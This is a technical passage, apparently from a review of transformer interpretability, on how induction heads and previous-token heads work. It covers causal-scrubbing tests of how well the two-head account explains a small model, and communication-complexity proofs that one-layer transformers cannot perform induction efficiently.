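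Oddly, with attention patterns restored, removing all eight heads did less damage than removing only the five. This is probably because the previous-token heads also add unhelpful information to the values, which does more harm once the other heads are gone. Singh and colleagues saw signs of this interference in a related experiment, where removing the previous-token heads sometimes improved accuracy.

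To map the connections, the researchers left only one head active in each layer, again restoring the second layer's values. Head 1 in the first layer worked with Head 3 in the second, Head 2 worked with Heads 1, 2 and 3, and Head 5 worked with Heads 1 and 3. The strongest pair, Head 2 with Head 3, reached 90%. So one previous-token head can supply several induction heads, and one induction head can read from several previous-token heads.

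Singh and colleagues also calculated a version of the composition score for the same model. The score detected the most important links, including those from first-layer Head 2 to second-layer Heads 1 and 3, but it was much noisier than the experiments on the running model.

V-composition played a large role in Singh and colleagues' model but not in the 2021 model, where Elhage and colleagues confirmed with a separate test that it had little effect on predictions. The difference may come from the task. Singh and colleagues trained their model to predict only the final label, from a set of five, whereas a language model has to predict every token from a large vocabulary. The matching half of the circuit looks much the same in both models, but the copying half can evidently involve other heads.

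### The same two stages with continuous vectors

All the models so far match a token or an image to an exact copy of itself. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* tests whether the same structure appears when nothing ever repeats exactly. Each input is a sequence of random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ followed by a query vector

$$e = C\, e_{t_0} + \xi$$

where $t_0$ is a random position in the sequence, $C$ is a fixed matrix and $\xi$ is random noise. The query therefore resembles one earlier vector and is unrelated to the rest. The model has to output a fixed linear transformation of the *next* vector, $e_{t_0+1}$.

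In one typical setting, the sequence has eight vectors of 16 numbers each, and each number in the query has a correlation of about 0.69 with the corresponding number in the matching vector. The noise makes the query statistically like any other vector, so the model can't recognise the match by a special mark. It also can't memorise which vector follows which, because every input contains new random vectors.

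The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures, which include MLPs. One was the two-layer model whose attention the previous section described, which had previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second. The researchers also varied the number of layers from 2 to 32, the sequence length, and the size of the vectors. Whenever a model solved the task, it had at least one head that scored highly as a previous-token head and one that scored highly as an induction head.

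These scores measure only where heads attend. Unlike Singh and colleagues, the researchers didn't remove previous-token heads to check that the induction heads depended on them, so their evidence that the two stages are connected is less direct.

A second experiment does show that what the model learned is useful beyond random vectors. The researchers froze all of a trained model except its input and output embeddings, then trained new embeddings on Singh and colleagues' handwritten-character task. The model reached 90% accuracy with no more than a third of the computation needed to train a whole model from scratch. Since the frozen layers had been trained only on random vectors, the new embeddings must have translated characters and labels into a form that those layers could already match and copy.

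## How much of a small model's behaviour does the two-head account explain?

The experiments so far show that previous-token heads pass information to induction heads in small trained models. They don't show how much of an induction head's behaviour depends on this connection, since the head may also use other information. One way to measure this is to replace everything that is irrelevant under the two-head account and see how well the model predicts. If the account is complete, the predictions shouldn't get worse.

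The usual measure of performance is the loss, the average over many tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better.

### Giving each head an ideal attention pattern

Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described an early test of this kind in a comment that Olsson and colleagues printed with their 2022 paper. His group had trained two-layer attention-only transformers, which often contained one previous-token head and one induction head. They replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the damage with that from ablating the head (removing its output).

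Replacing the previous-token head with an ideal version that attended only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference, so the ideal version worked almost as well as the real head.

The ideal version of the induction head attended only to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, and it recovered about 65% of the head's benefit. Adding matches on two preceding tokens, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter or so came from attention that neither rule describes.

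These replacements test where each head attends, but not how it gets the information to do so. When Scherlis's group idealised the previous-token head, for example, the other first-layer heads could still contribute to the induction head's keys.

### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter test that also covers the connections between heads. The researchers write down which information each part of the model is supposed to use. They then replace everything else at once with activations (the numbers a component outputs) from other texts.

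The general method also allows swaps between inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects even numbers. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the component's activation for one even number with its activation for another shouldn't change the model's output. The induction study mostly used a simpler version, in which every replacement for a given text came from one other, randomly chosen text.

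Redwood Research preferred replacing a component's activations with those from an unrelated text to setting them to zero, because the rest of the model may never normally receive a zero. Suppose a model has learned to use a spare component whenever the main one outputs zero. Setting the main component's activations to zero would trigger the spare, so the main component would look irrelevant. Activations from an unrelated text wouldn't trigger the spare, so the predictions would get worse, showing that the main component matters.

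The same first-layer output can matter for an induction head's keys but not for its values. The researchers therefore rewrote the model in an equivalent form, with separate copies of the first layer for the queries, keys and values. In the Tavrock story, they could then keep the embedding of "rock" in the values but replace the first layer's contribution to those values with its contribution from an unrelated text. If the head copies only the embedding, it should still predict "rock".

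### The model, the tokens and the baseline

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They tested the model on 300-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

They measured the loss only after certain tokens, where induction tends to help. To choose these tokens, they compared two simple ways to predict what follows a token A. The first used only how often each token B follows A in general. The second started from the same probabilities, but raised the logit of B each time B had followed A earlier in the text, and lowered it each time something else had. They included A if the second method was better on average by at least a small margin.

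The researchers then included every occurrence of a listed token, whether or not induction gave the right answer there. The test therefore also covers what determines when the model uses induction.

At these positions, the intact model had an average loss of 0.160. When the researchers took the output of both induction heads from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is fairly small: it corresponds to the induction heads raising the probability of the correct token by about 5% on (geometric) average. The score for any hypothesis is the share of this difference that it recovers:

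$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160} \times 100\%$$

where $L$ is the loss after the replacements. A loss of 0.180, for instance, would give a score of 62%.

### The simple account recovers about a third

The researchers split the two-head account into three claims and tested each one separately:

- **Queries:** the induction heads' queries depend only on the embedding of the current token. This recovered 51%.
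- **Keys:** the keys depend only on what the previous-token head reads from the preceding position, and this head's attention pattern doesn't depend on the text. This recovered 79%.
- **Values:** the values depend only on the embedding of the attended token. This recovered 90%.

When they made all three sets of replacements together, they recovered only 35%. The loss was about 0.194, closer to that of the model without working induction heads than to that of the intact model. The researchers had described the experiment to some of the people who worked on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right.

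The joint score is much lower than any of the separate ones because an induction head needs all three inputs at once. If each set of replacements preserved a fixed fraction of the head's benefit, whatever happened to the other inputs, the joint score would be the product of the three. This gives 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, almost exactly the measured result. The same calculation also works for each of the four refinements that the researchers tried next:

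| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Product of the three | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
| 2. Also use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
| 3. Also leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but specify what the same-token heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

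### What the four refinements added

Many first-layer heads attend substantially to the current position and so add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream at that position. An induction head can learn to read this copy along with the original embedding. The first refinement accounted for this, and it also let the keys use what every first-layer head reads from the previous position, since the designated previous-token head may not be the only one that attends to it.

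The attention patterns of the first-layer heads still came from the unrelated text, so the heads could not adjust their attention to the current one. Even so, the joint score rose from 35% to 62%.

The second refinement let the queries and keys use the last three positions, which raised the joint score to 76%. A head with this information can prefer places where two or three tokens match. Three positions were the fewest that captured nearly all of the effect. This finding agrees with Scherlis's result for two-token matches and with the extra first-layer head that Elhage and colleagues found in their corrected diagram.

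The third refinement came from looking at what the first-layer heads do. Two of them, and to some extent a third, often attend to every copy of the current token so far. In one text, when the current token was "Democratic", such a head attended to every place it had appeared.

These same-token heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Every copy of a token enters the first layer with the same embedding, and this model keeps position information out of the values, so attending to the earlier copies gives the same output as attending to the current token alone. In effect, a same-token head adds one more copy of the current token to the residual stream, and the induction heads use that copy in their queries.

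The first two refinements did not capture this because they used attention patterns from another text, where the copies are in different places. With such a pattern, a head that always attends to copies might put only 30% of its attention on them. The joint score reached 91% when the researchers left the three same-token heads and the previous-token head untouched in the queries and keys.

However, leaving a head untouched means making no claim about what it does. If the researchers had left the whole model untouched, they would have scored 100% and learned nothing. The fourth refinement therefore replaced this exemption with a specific claim, that the same-token heads matter only because they act as if they attended to the current token. The researchers split each head's output into two parts:

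$$\text{output} = \text{output if it attended only to the current token} + \text{remainder}$$

The researchers kept the first part, took the remainder from the unrelated text, and dropped the exemption for the previous-token head. The joint score fell to 86%, but they preferred this version because it rules out more and still explains most of the effect. The queries alone recovered 97%, up from 87% in the second refinement, and the only change to them was the added claim about same-token heads.

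Part of the remaining gap comes from irregularities in the previous-token head. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and from "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually around quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops. In another experiment, the researchers borrowed the head's attention only from positions of the same kind, typical or atypical, and the joint score rose to 89%.

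### How badly does the simple account fail?

The simple account's score of 35% is poor, but most of the later improvement didn't require a different idea of induction. The joint score rose by 51 points between the simple account and the fourth refinement. The first refinement added 27 of these points and the claim about same-token heads added 10, both by letting the model use further copies of information the simple account already includes: the current token in the queries, the previous token in the keys and the attended token in the values. The other 14 points, from the second refinement, came from information about other tokens.

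The simple account therefore describes fairly well what the heads compare and copy, but it leaves out many of the routes through which that information reaches them. This helps explain why Scherlis's percentages were higher. His group replaced one head's attention at a time, which left most of these routes intact.

The two tests also treat irregular attention differently. Scherlis's ideal previous-token head attended to the previous token at every position, whereas causal scrubbing used a real attention pattern from another text, including its exceptions. If the head skipped a token in that text, it would skip a token at the same position in the text under test, perhaps where a match was needed. So some of the loss in the keys comes from noise that causal scrubbing adds.

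All these scores come from one small model without MLPs, and from tokens that the researchers selected because induction helps predict what follows them. The scores were lower over all tokens. The researchers also revised their hypotheses after seeing each result, so the later scores partly result from fitting the account to this model.

### What the percentages mean

*Causal scrubbing* notes in its appendix that the recovered percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't really a fraction. It would exceed 100% if the replaced activations had been making the model's predictions worse.

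In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, a co-author wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether the lower scores meant that an explanation was nearly complete or too incomplete to be useful. Another commenter worried that the test is too strict about what counts as a circuit.

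High scores can mislead as well. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. It was good at ranking hypotheses about the order in which a program added four digits. But false hypotheses could score well, because replacements that improve some predictions and worsen others can leave the average loss unchanged. The method also could not distinguish computing $x_0 > x_1$ directly from checking that $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$, if the hypothesis treated the whole comparison as one step.

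For induction, we can see how much such cancellation matters, because Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, repeated the analysis with a stricter measure. Their model had the same design as the earlier one, and its previous-token and induction heads were in the same places, so it may well be the same model. They calculated the change in loss for each token and averaged its absolute size:

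$$\text{explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}{\text{average of } |L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}$$

where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when the induction heads receive an unrelated text. An improvement on one token can no longer make up for a mistake on another.

One passage in their data mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicted "Folk" by induction. After the replacements, the model was worse at induction, so it gave "Jazz" a higher probability. The earlier measure would count this in favour of the hypothesis because the loss went down. The stricter measure counts it as an error because the modified model no longer behaves like the original.

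By this measure, the simple account explained 48.7% for queries, 53.3% for keys, 64.1% for values and 28.2% for all three together. Multiplying the three separate scores gives only 17%, so the joint score isn't their product here, unlike in the earlier study. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested all tokens instead of a selected list, which probably accounts for some of the drop in scores. Adding what the first-layer heads take from the current and previous positions raised the joint score to 48.6%, and a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

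They then checked where the account still failed, and found that one of the two induction heads also copies earlier tokens that are likely to recur, such as proper names, regardless of what preceded them. This behaviour, which they called parroting, resembles what copying heads do in one-layer models. It requires the keys to contain the attended token itself, which the simple account rules out. Allowing this raised the joint score to 73.5%.

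So part of the unexplained effect isn't induction. The researchers also measured the unexplained share on two smaller sets of tokens, using the three-token window but before allowing for parroting. It was about 24% for tokens where induction is helpful, and 54% for less common tokens that had already appeared in the text.

Even a perfect score on this measure would show only that the chosen routes are sufficient. If several heads promote the same token, any majority of them can reproduce the result, and the test would not show that the others contribute. The eight overlapping induction heads in Singh and colleagues' model show that this can happen in practice.

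### Later tests

Few researchers have applied full causal scrubbing since, partly because it takes a lot of computation. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the number of paths through a model grows exponentially, and each requires running part of the model. Their method, ACDC, searches for circuits automatically and tests only whether each connection matters.

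Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran statistical tests on the induction circuit that ACDC had found in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Every connection in the circuit made a significant difference. After removing the circuit, they found no sign that the remaining model's performance tracked the full model's, but with only 40 sequences they could have missed a weak relationship.

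The circuit failed the third test, which checks whether it performs as well as the full model. If it did, the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the inputs, but the circuit did better on only 3%. Like the scrubbing results, this suggests that the circuit is necessary for the behaviour but leaves out other parts of the model that improve the predictions. However, this result isn't directly comparable with the scrubbing results, because Shi and colleagues set the removed connections to zero.

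The score also depends on how much of the model stays intact around the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models. When they kept every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, its accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the connections ACDC had selected. Redwood Research's induction tests also restricted individual connections, so comparing their 35% with a score from a looser test would be unfair.

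Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with different connections were largely interchangeable, so a good score for one set of connections doesn't show that it is the only correct description.

Causal scrubbing remains hard to pass even for models built to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights at zero, so that each component has few connections. Their circuits weren't fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standard, and the researchers used an easier test, replacing activations with their average.

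## Why does induction need two attention layers?

In the Tavrock story, a first-layer head can't detect that "Tav" came just before "rock", because no earlier layer has recorded it. This explains why a single head fails, but not why a large one-layer model must fail. A full transformer layer also has an MLP, which can combine the information the heads copy to the current position. If the heads copied the whole text there, a large enough MLP could find the earlier "Tav" and identify the token after it without a second attention layer.

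The model could do this in at least two ways. It could have one head for every earlier position, with each head copying the token at that position into a separate part of a very wide residual stream. Or it could use a single head and numbers with a great many digits. Suppose the text consists of 0s and 1s, and the value at position $j$ is the token times $10^{-j}$. A head that attends equally to all positions outputs the average of these values. Multiplying the average by the length of the text gives a number whose digits after the decimal point are the text, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.1011.

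As the text gets longer, the first trick needs more heads and dimensions, and the second needs more digits. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that every one-layer solution needs more of at least one of these as the text grows.

### The task and the theorem

The proof needs an exact version of the induction rule. Given a text $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the model must output at each position $i$ the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of $w_i$:

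$$\text{output}_i = w_{j+1}, \qquad j = \max\{\, j' < i : w_{j'} = w_i \,\}$$

If the current token has not appeared earlier, the model must output a special symbol, ⊥. In the text A C A B A, the correct output at the last A is B, because the most recent earlier A was followed by B.

Now take a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision for each number. If it solves this task for every text of length $n$ over an alphabet of just three symbols, then

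$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product $hmp$ must be at least some fixed fraction of $n$.

The theorem allows queries, keys and values to be any functions of a token and its position, and the output to be any function of the final vector at a position. This covers MLPs of unlimited size, before or after the attention heads, as long as they work on one position at a time. The essential restriction is that information moves between positions only once.

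### The proof

The proof uses INDEX, a standard problem in communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$.

Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so her message has to contain at least $k$ bits. With fewer, there would be fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings would share a message. If Bob needs a bit where they differ, he will give the same answer for both and be wrong for one.

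Sanford and colleagues turn this problem into an induction task. Alice and Bob together write a text of $n = 2k+1$ tokens, using the symbols 0, 1 and ?:

$$e_1\; f_1\; e_2\; f_2\; \dots\; e_k\; f_k\; ?$$

The $f$ tokens are Alice's bits. Bob supplies the $e$ tokens, writing ? at $e_{i^*}$ and 0 everywhere else. The text always ends in ?, and the only earlier ? comes just before the bit that Bob needs. A model that does induction correctly therefore outputs that bit at the last position.

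For example, if Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob needs the third, the text is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

How much does Alice have to tell Bob before he can work out the model's last output on his own? Take one head. Its final query $q$ comes from the ? at the end, so both of them know it. The head's output is a weighted average over all positions, and we can split the sums into Alice's positions and the rest:

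$$\text{output} = \frac{S_A + S_B}{Z_A + Z_B}, \qquad S_A = \sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} e^{q \cdot k_j}\, v_j, \qquad Z_A = \sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} e^{q \cdot k_j}$$

where $S_B$ and $Z_B$ are the same sums over the other positions.

In a one-layer model, the key and value at a position depend only on the token there and its place in the text. Alice can therefore calculate $S_A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing any of Bob's tokens, and Bob can calculate $S_B$ and $Z_B$ without knowing hers. However long the text is, she only has to send him $S_A$, which is a list of $m$ numbers, and $Z_A$, which is a single number.

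The numbers Alice sends also have to be short. Because of the exponentials, $S_A$ and $Z_A$ can be enormous, so she sends $S_A / Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$ instead. The first is an average of her value vectors, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Sanford and colleagues show that if she rounds each number to $3p$ bits of precision, Bob can calculate the head's output to within $2^{-p}$, which is accurate enough. Her message for all $h$ heads then takes at most $Chmp$ bits, for some constant $C$.

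With this message Bob can run the rest of the model himself and read off the answer. But we already know that no message shorter than $k$ bits can solve INDEX, so

$$C\,hmp \;\ge\; k = \frac{n-1}{2}$$

and $hmp$ must grow in proportion to $n$.

The proof fails for a two-layer model because Alice can no longer calculate her sums in advance. A previous-token head in the first layer writes $e_i$ into the residual stream at the position of $f_i$, so the second layer's keys at Alice's positions depend on Bob's tokens, which she doesn't know.

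The argument also applies to tasks other than induction. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same reduction for a model that reads a list of a graph's edges and must find where the only edge leaving a given point leads. For a one-layer model, the product of the number of heads, dimension and precision must grow in proportion to the number of edges.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the product $hmp$, which does not imply that a model can freely exchange heads for dimensions. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites a result on a different task, which two narrow heads can solve but one head of any width cannot.

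### How small can a two-layer model be?

By contrast, Sanford and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can solve the same task on a text of $n$ tokens with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision, if the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. Doubling the text's length doubles the minimum size of a one-layer model but adds only a constant amount to the size a two-layer model needs. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20.

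One such construction comes from Bietti and colleagues, whose second layer is the associative memory described earlier. Their first layer is a memory of the same kind, but it stores pairs of neighbouring positions. As Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, restate it, the key matrix is

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}$$

where $p_t$ is the embedding of position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. The matrix turns the embedding of each position into the embedding of the next one. The key at position $t-1$ therefore matches the query at position $t$, and the head attends to the previous token.

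This matrix needs a separate term for every position, so it can't help at positions beyond $T$. Wang and Sato point out that a single vector $r_{-1}$, meaning "one position back", can replace all the position pairs if the model encodes relative distance instead. They trained both kinds of model on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on sequences of 256. The previous-token head with absolute positions worked poorly beyond about position 100, and the model's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. The model with relative positions kept a strong previous-token head throughout and reached 90%.

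Bietti and colleagues use random vectors to keep tokens distinct, so the dimension has to grow with the number of tokens, though slowly. Keeping the dimension constant requires high precision instead. For example, tokens placed at equal intervals around a circle need only two coordinates each. A token's dot product is still largest with itself, but with 50,000 tokens, its dot product with its nearest neighbour is only about 8 billionths lower. The head would have to multiply its scores by more than a billion for softmax to give the two clearly different weights. Trained heads are unlikely to work like this, but the example shows that two layers can perform induction with very few dimensions.

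#### When there are several earlier matches

The construction also depends on which earlier match should count. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer parts, gives one version that uses the most recent match and another that uses the most frequent continuation. In the text A C A B D A C D C, the last C has two earlier copies, the first followed by A and the second by D. The first version predicts D. In the second, A and D are tied, and the tie is broken alphabetically, so it predicts A.

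The version for the most recent match is close to the circuit in the worked example, but adds a small position-dependent term, such as $-1/(j+1)$, to the score at position $j$, so that later matches score higher. Between positions 999 and 1,000, this term differs by only about one millionth, so the head has to multiply all its scores by several million before softmax puts nearly all its attention on the later match.

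To find the most frequent continuation, the second layer counts how often each possible pair of tokens has occurred so far, instead of searching for a match. A feed-forward network then compares the counts for pairs that begin with the current token. This is feasible for a four-letter alphabet, but a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 2.5 billion counts, as many as the table of word pairs that induction is supposed to make unnecessary.

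### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what happens as texts get longer, so it says little about a particular model with a fixed context. The small models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, and a context of 2,048 tokens. If each number has 16 bits of precision, the proof allows Alice to send at least $12 \times 65 \times 48$, or about 37,000 bits. (Each head sends 64 numbers for the values and one for the total weight, and each number gets $3p = 48$ bits.)

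A text of 2,047 tokens with three symbols gives Alice only 1,023 bits to convey. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000, her tokens would contain only about 16,000 bits. The proof therefore can't rule out a one-layer model of this size that performs induction over its whole context. The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues failed for a more specific reason. They had no MLPs, so they were limited to word pairs and skip-trigrams.

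The theorem also applies only to models that give the right answer on every possible text. A model could fail on the texts Alice and Bob write and still do well on ordinary prose. Sanford and colleagues mention a bound by Peng and colleagues that applies to average inputs, but it is for a related task, function composition. In that task the text lists the values of two functions, $g$ and $h$, followed by an input $x$, and the model has to find $h(g(x))$.

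We can't predict what a model will learn in training just from a limit on what it can represent. In experiments, Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer transformers on their version of the induction task, but succeeded with two layers.

Finally, the argument depends on limited precision, since Alice could otherwise put her whole string into one number. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) uses a different technique to give the first bounds for one-layer softmax transformers without that limit. These bounds have to restrict the size of the output MLP instead, because with unlimited digits, attention can encode the whole input, as in the 0.1011 example, and a large enough MLP can then compute anything from it. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) applies a refined version of this technique to function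 composition, and proves that a one-layer model can't solve it if the model's size grows more slowly than every power of $n$. Neither result is about the induction task.

### Three layers without positional encodings

A previous-token head needs information about which position comes just before the current one. Some transformers have no positional encodings, so the input to their first-layer heads doesn't contain this information. But causal attention still provides some information about order, because later positions can attend to more tokens than earlier ones.

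Wang and Sato use this to build an induction circuit with three layers:

1. The first layer works out each position's number. The text begins with a start token that carries a 1 in a coordinate where every other token has a 0. A head that attends equally to everything so far therefore reads $1/t$ at position $t$, and the MLP converts this to $t$.
2. The second layer is the previous-token head. Every query is the same, and the key at position $i$ gives a score of $C \cdot i$, where $C$ is a large constant. The head therefore attends to the latest position available. With $C = 5$, that position gets over 99% of the attention.
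3. The third layer is an ordinary induction head.

The second step works only if a token can't attend to itself. In a standard causal model, the latest available position is the current one, so the head would copy the current token instead of the previous one.

This problem seems fixable, since the head could use a score that peaks one position earlier. If the first layer's MLP also writes the square of each position number, the second-layer head can compute

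$$s_{ti} = C\left(2(t-1)\,i - i^2\right)$$

which is largest at $i = t-1$, even when the head can attend to position $t$.

The construction shows that three layers are enough without positional encodings, but not that two are too few.

### Chained lookups

The same approach can show what further layers add. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a task they call k-hop induction, in which the result of one lookup becomes the starting point for the next. They write $\mathrm{find}^1(i)$ for the position that an induction head should attend to from position $i$:

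$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : w_{j-1} = w_i \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1\!\left(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\right)$$

The answer is the token at position $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$, or ⊥ if the chain ends too soon.

Their example is the text b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last token is a, and the most recent earlier a, at position 6, is followed by b, so the one-hop answer is b. For the two-hop answer, the search continues backwards from that b, at position 7. The nearest earlier b, at position 4, is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c.

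Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer can follow $k$ hops with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, rather than an extra layer for every hop, using one head per layer and a constant dimension. The first two layers are the usual previous-token head and induction head, except that the induction head also records where it found its match. Every position then has a pointer to the position one hop back.

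The third layer follows each position's pointer and copies the pointer it finds there, which leads two hops back. The fourth layer does the same with the two-hop pointers to reach four hops back, the fifth reaches eight, and so on. For other numbers of hops, the model combines pointers of different lengths, such as two hops and then four to make six. These later layers rely on Q-composition, because a pointer from an earlier head determines where each head attends.

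Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on texts of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. The construction allows up to 7 hops with four layers and 15 with five, but in a closer analysis of the results, the threshold fell at the depth the formula predicts. The trained models' attention patterns also corresponded closely to the kind of intermediate pointers the construction uses.

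Sanford and colleagues show that to do the same, a model's depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, if $k$ grows as a power of the text length (up to its square root) and the number of heads times the dimension stays somewhat below $k$. Their proof assumes a conjecture about parallel computing, in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that the number of rounds these machines need to tell one large cycle of points from two cycles of half the size grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

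Such a network of machines can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. The researchers encode the cycles as a text in which every two hops move one step around a cycle. After $k$ hops, the answer shows whether the path has returned to its starting point, as it would in the smaller cycle. If a transformer could solve k-hop induction with too few layers, the machines could therefore simulate it to tell the cycles apart faster than the conjecture allows.

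Later work avoids this assumption in a related case. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) describes a method for proving lower bounds on the width of transformers with a fixed number of layers, and applies it to another task built from repeated lookups. Width again means the product of the number of heads, the dimension and the precision.

A one-layer model can also compensate for its lack of depth by writing out intermediate tokens before it answers. Sanford and colleagues prove that it needs at least $k$ such tokens for $k$ hops, unless the product of its head count, dimension and precision grows at least as fast as $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the length of the text. By contrast, a deeper transformer can follow many chains at once, because every position updates its pointer in parallel.

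These results all concern hops from one single-token match to the next. Matching several preceding tokens in one lookup has its own requirements for heads and layers. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) derives some of them with similar communication arguments.

### Building the shift into a single layer

If one-layer models fail because their keys don't contain the preceding token, then changing the keys should fix the problem without a second layer. Olsson and colleagues tested this with an architecture they called smeared keys. Each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

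$$\tilde{k}_j = \lambda\, k_j + (1 - \lambda)\, k_{j-1}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned separately for each head, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The first token has nothing before it, so its key stays the same. Queries and values don't change either.

When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the key at "rock" is almost exactly the key of "Tav". A head whose QK circuit matches each token with itself will then attend from the second "Tav" to "rock". The values are not shifted, so the head copies "rock", and one layer can perform induction without a separate previous-token head.

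The circuit can work with imperfect mixing. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the keys are the same as with the imperfect previous-token head in the worked example, where the circuit still worked. But at $\lambda = 0.5$, the current and previous tokens count equally, so the head gives B and the A before it the same score.

Smeared keys are consistent with the one-layer theorem because they move information between neighbouring positions before attention begins. In the text that Alice and Bob write, the key at each of Alice's bits now contains part of Bob's preceding token, so Alice needs that token to calculate her sums, as she would in a two-layer model.

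Olsson and colleagues measured the effect by comparing how well models predicted tokens late in a text with how well they predicted earlier ones. During training, this measure improves sharply in larger models but not in ordinary one-layer models. With smeared keys, it also improved sharply in one-layer models, and the improvement came earlier than before in models with two or more layers.

This is good evidence that the missing ingredient was information about the preceding token, not the second layer itself. It is weaker evidence that exact induction accounts for the whole improvement, because a key that mixes two tokens also lets a head respond to familiar word pairs, which could improve predictions later in a text. Olsson and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this experiment.

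More recent designs build in a similar shift to improve performance. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) mixes both keys and values with those of the previous position:

$$\tilde{k}_j = a_1 k_j + a_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \tilde{v}_j = b_1 v_j + b_2 v_{j-1}$$

The four weights are learned. Setting $a_2$ and $b_1$ to 1 and the other two to 0 gives a one-layer induction head. The paper proves that this change reduces the depth and width that induction requires, and reports better performance or faster training in models from toy scale to more than 10 billion parameters.

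Momentum attention, another recent design, adds to each query and key a multiple $\gamma$ of its change since the previous position. The key becomes

$$\tilde{k}_j = k_j + \gamma\,(k_j - k_{j-1}) = (1+\gamma)\,k_j - \gamma\, k_{j-1}$$

so it also contains the preceding key, but with a minus sign when $\gamma$ is positive. To attend to B, the head therefore needs a QK circuit with negative entries on its diagonal, the opposite of an ordinary induction head. The same entries discourage it from attending to earlier copies of A.

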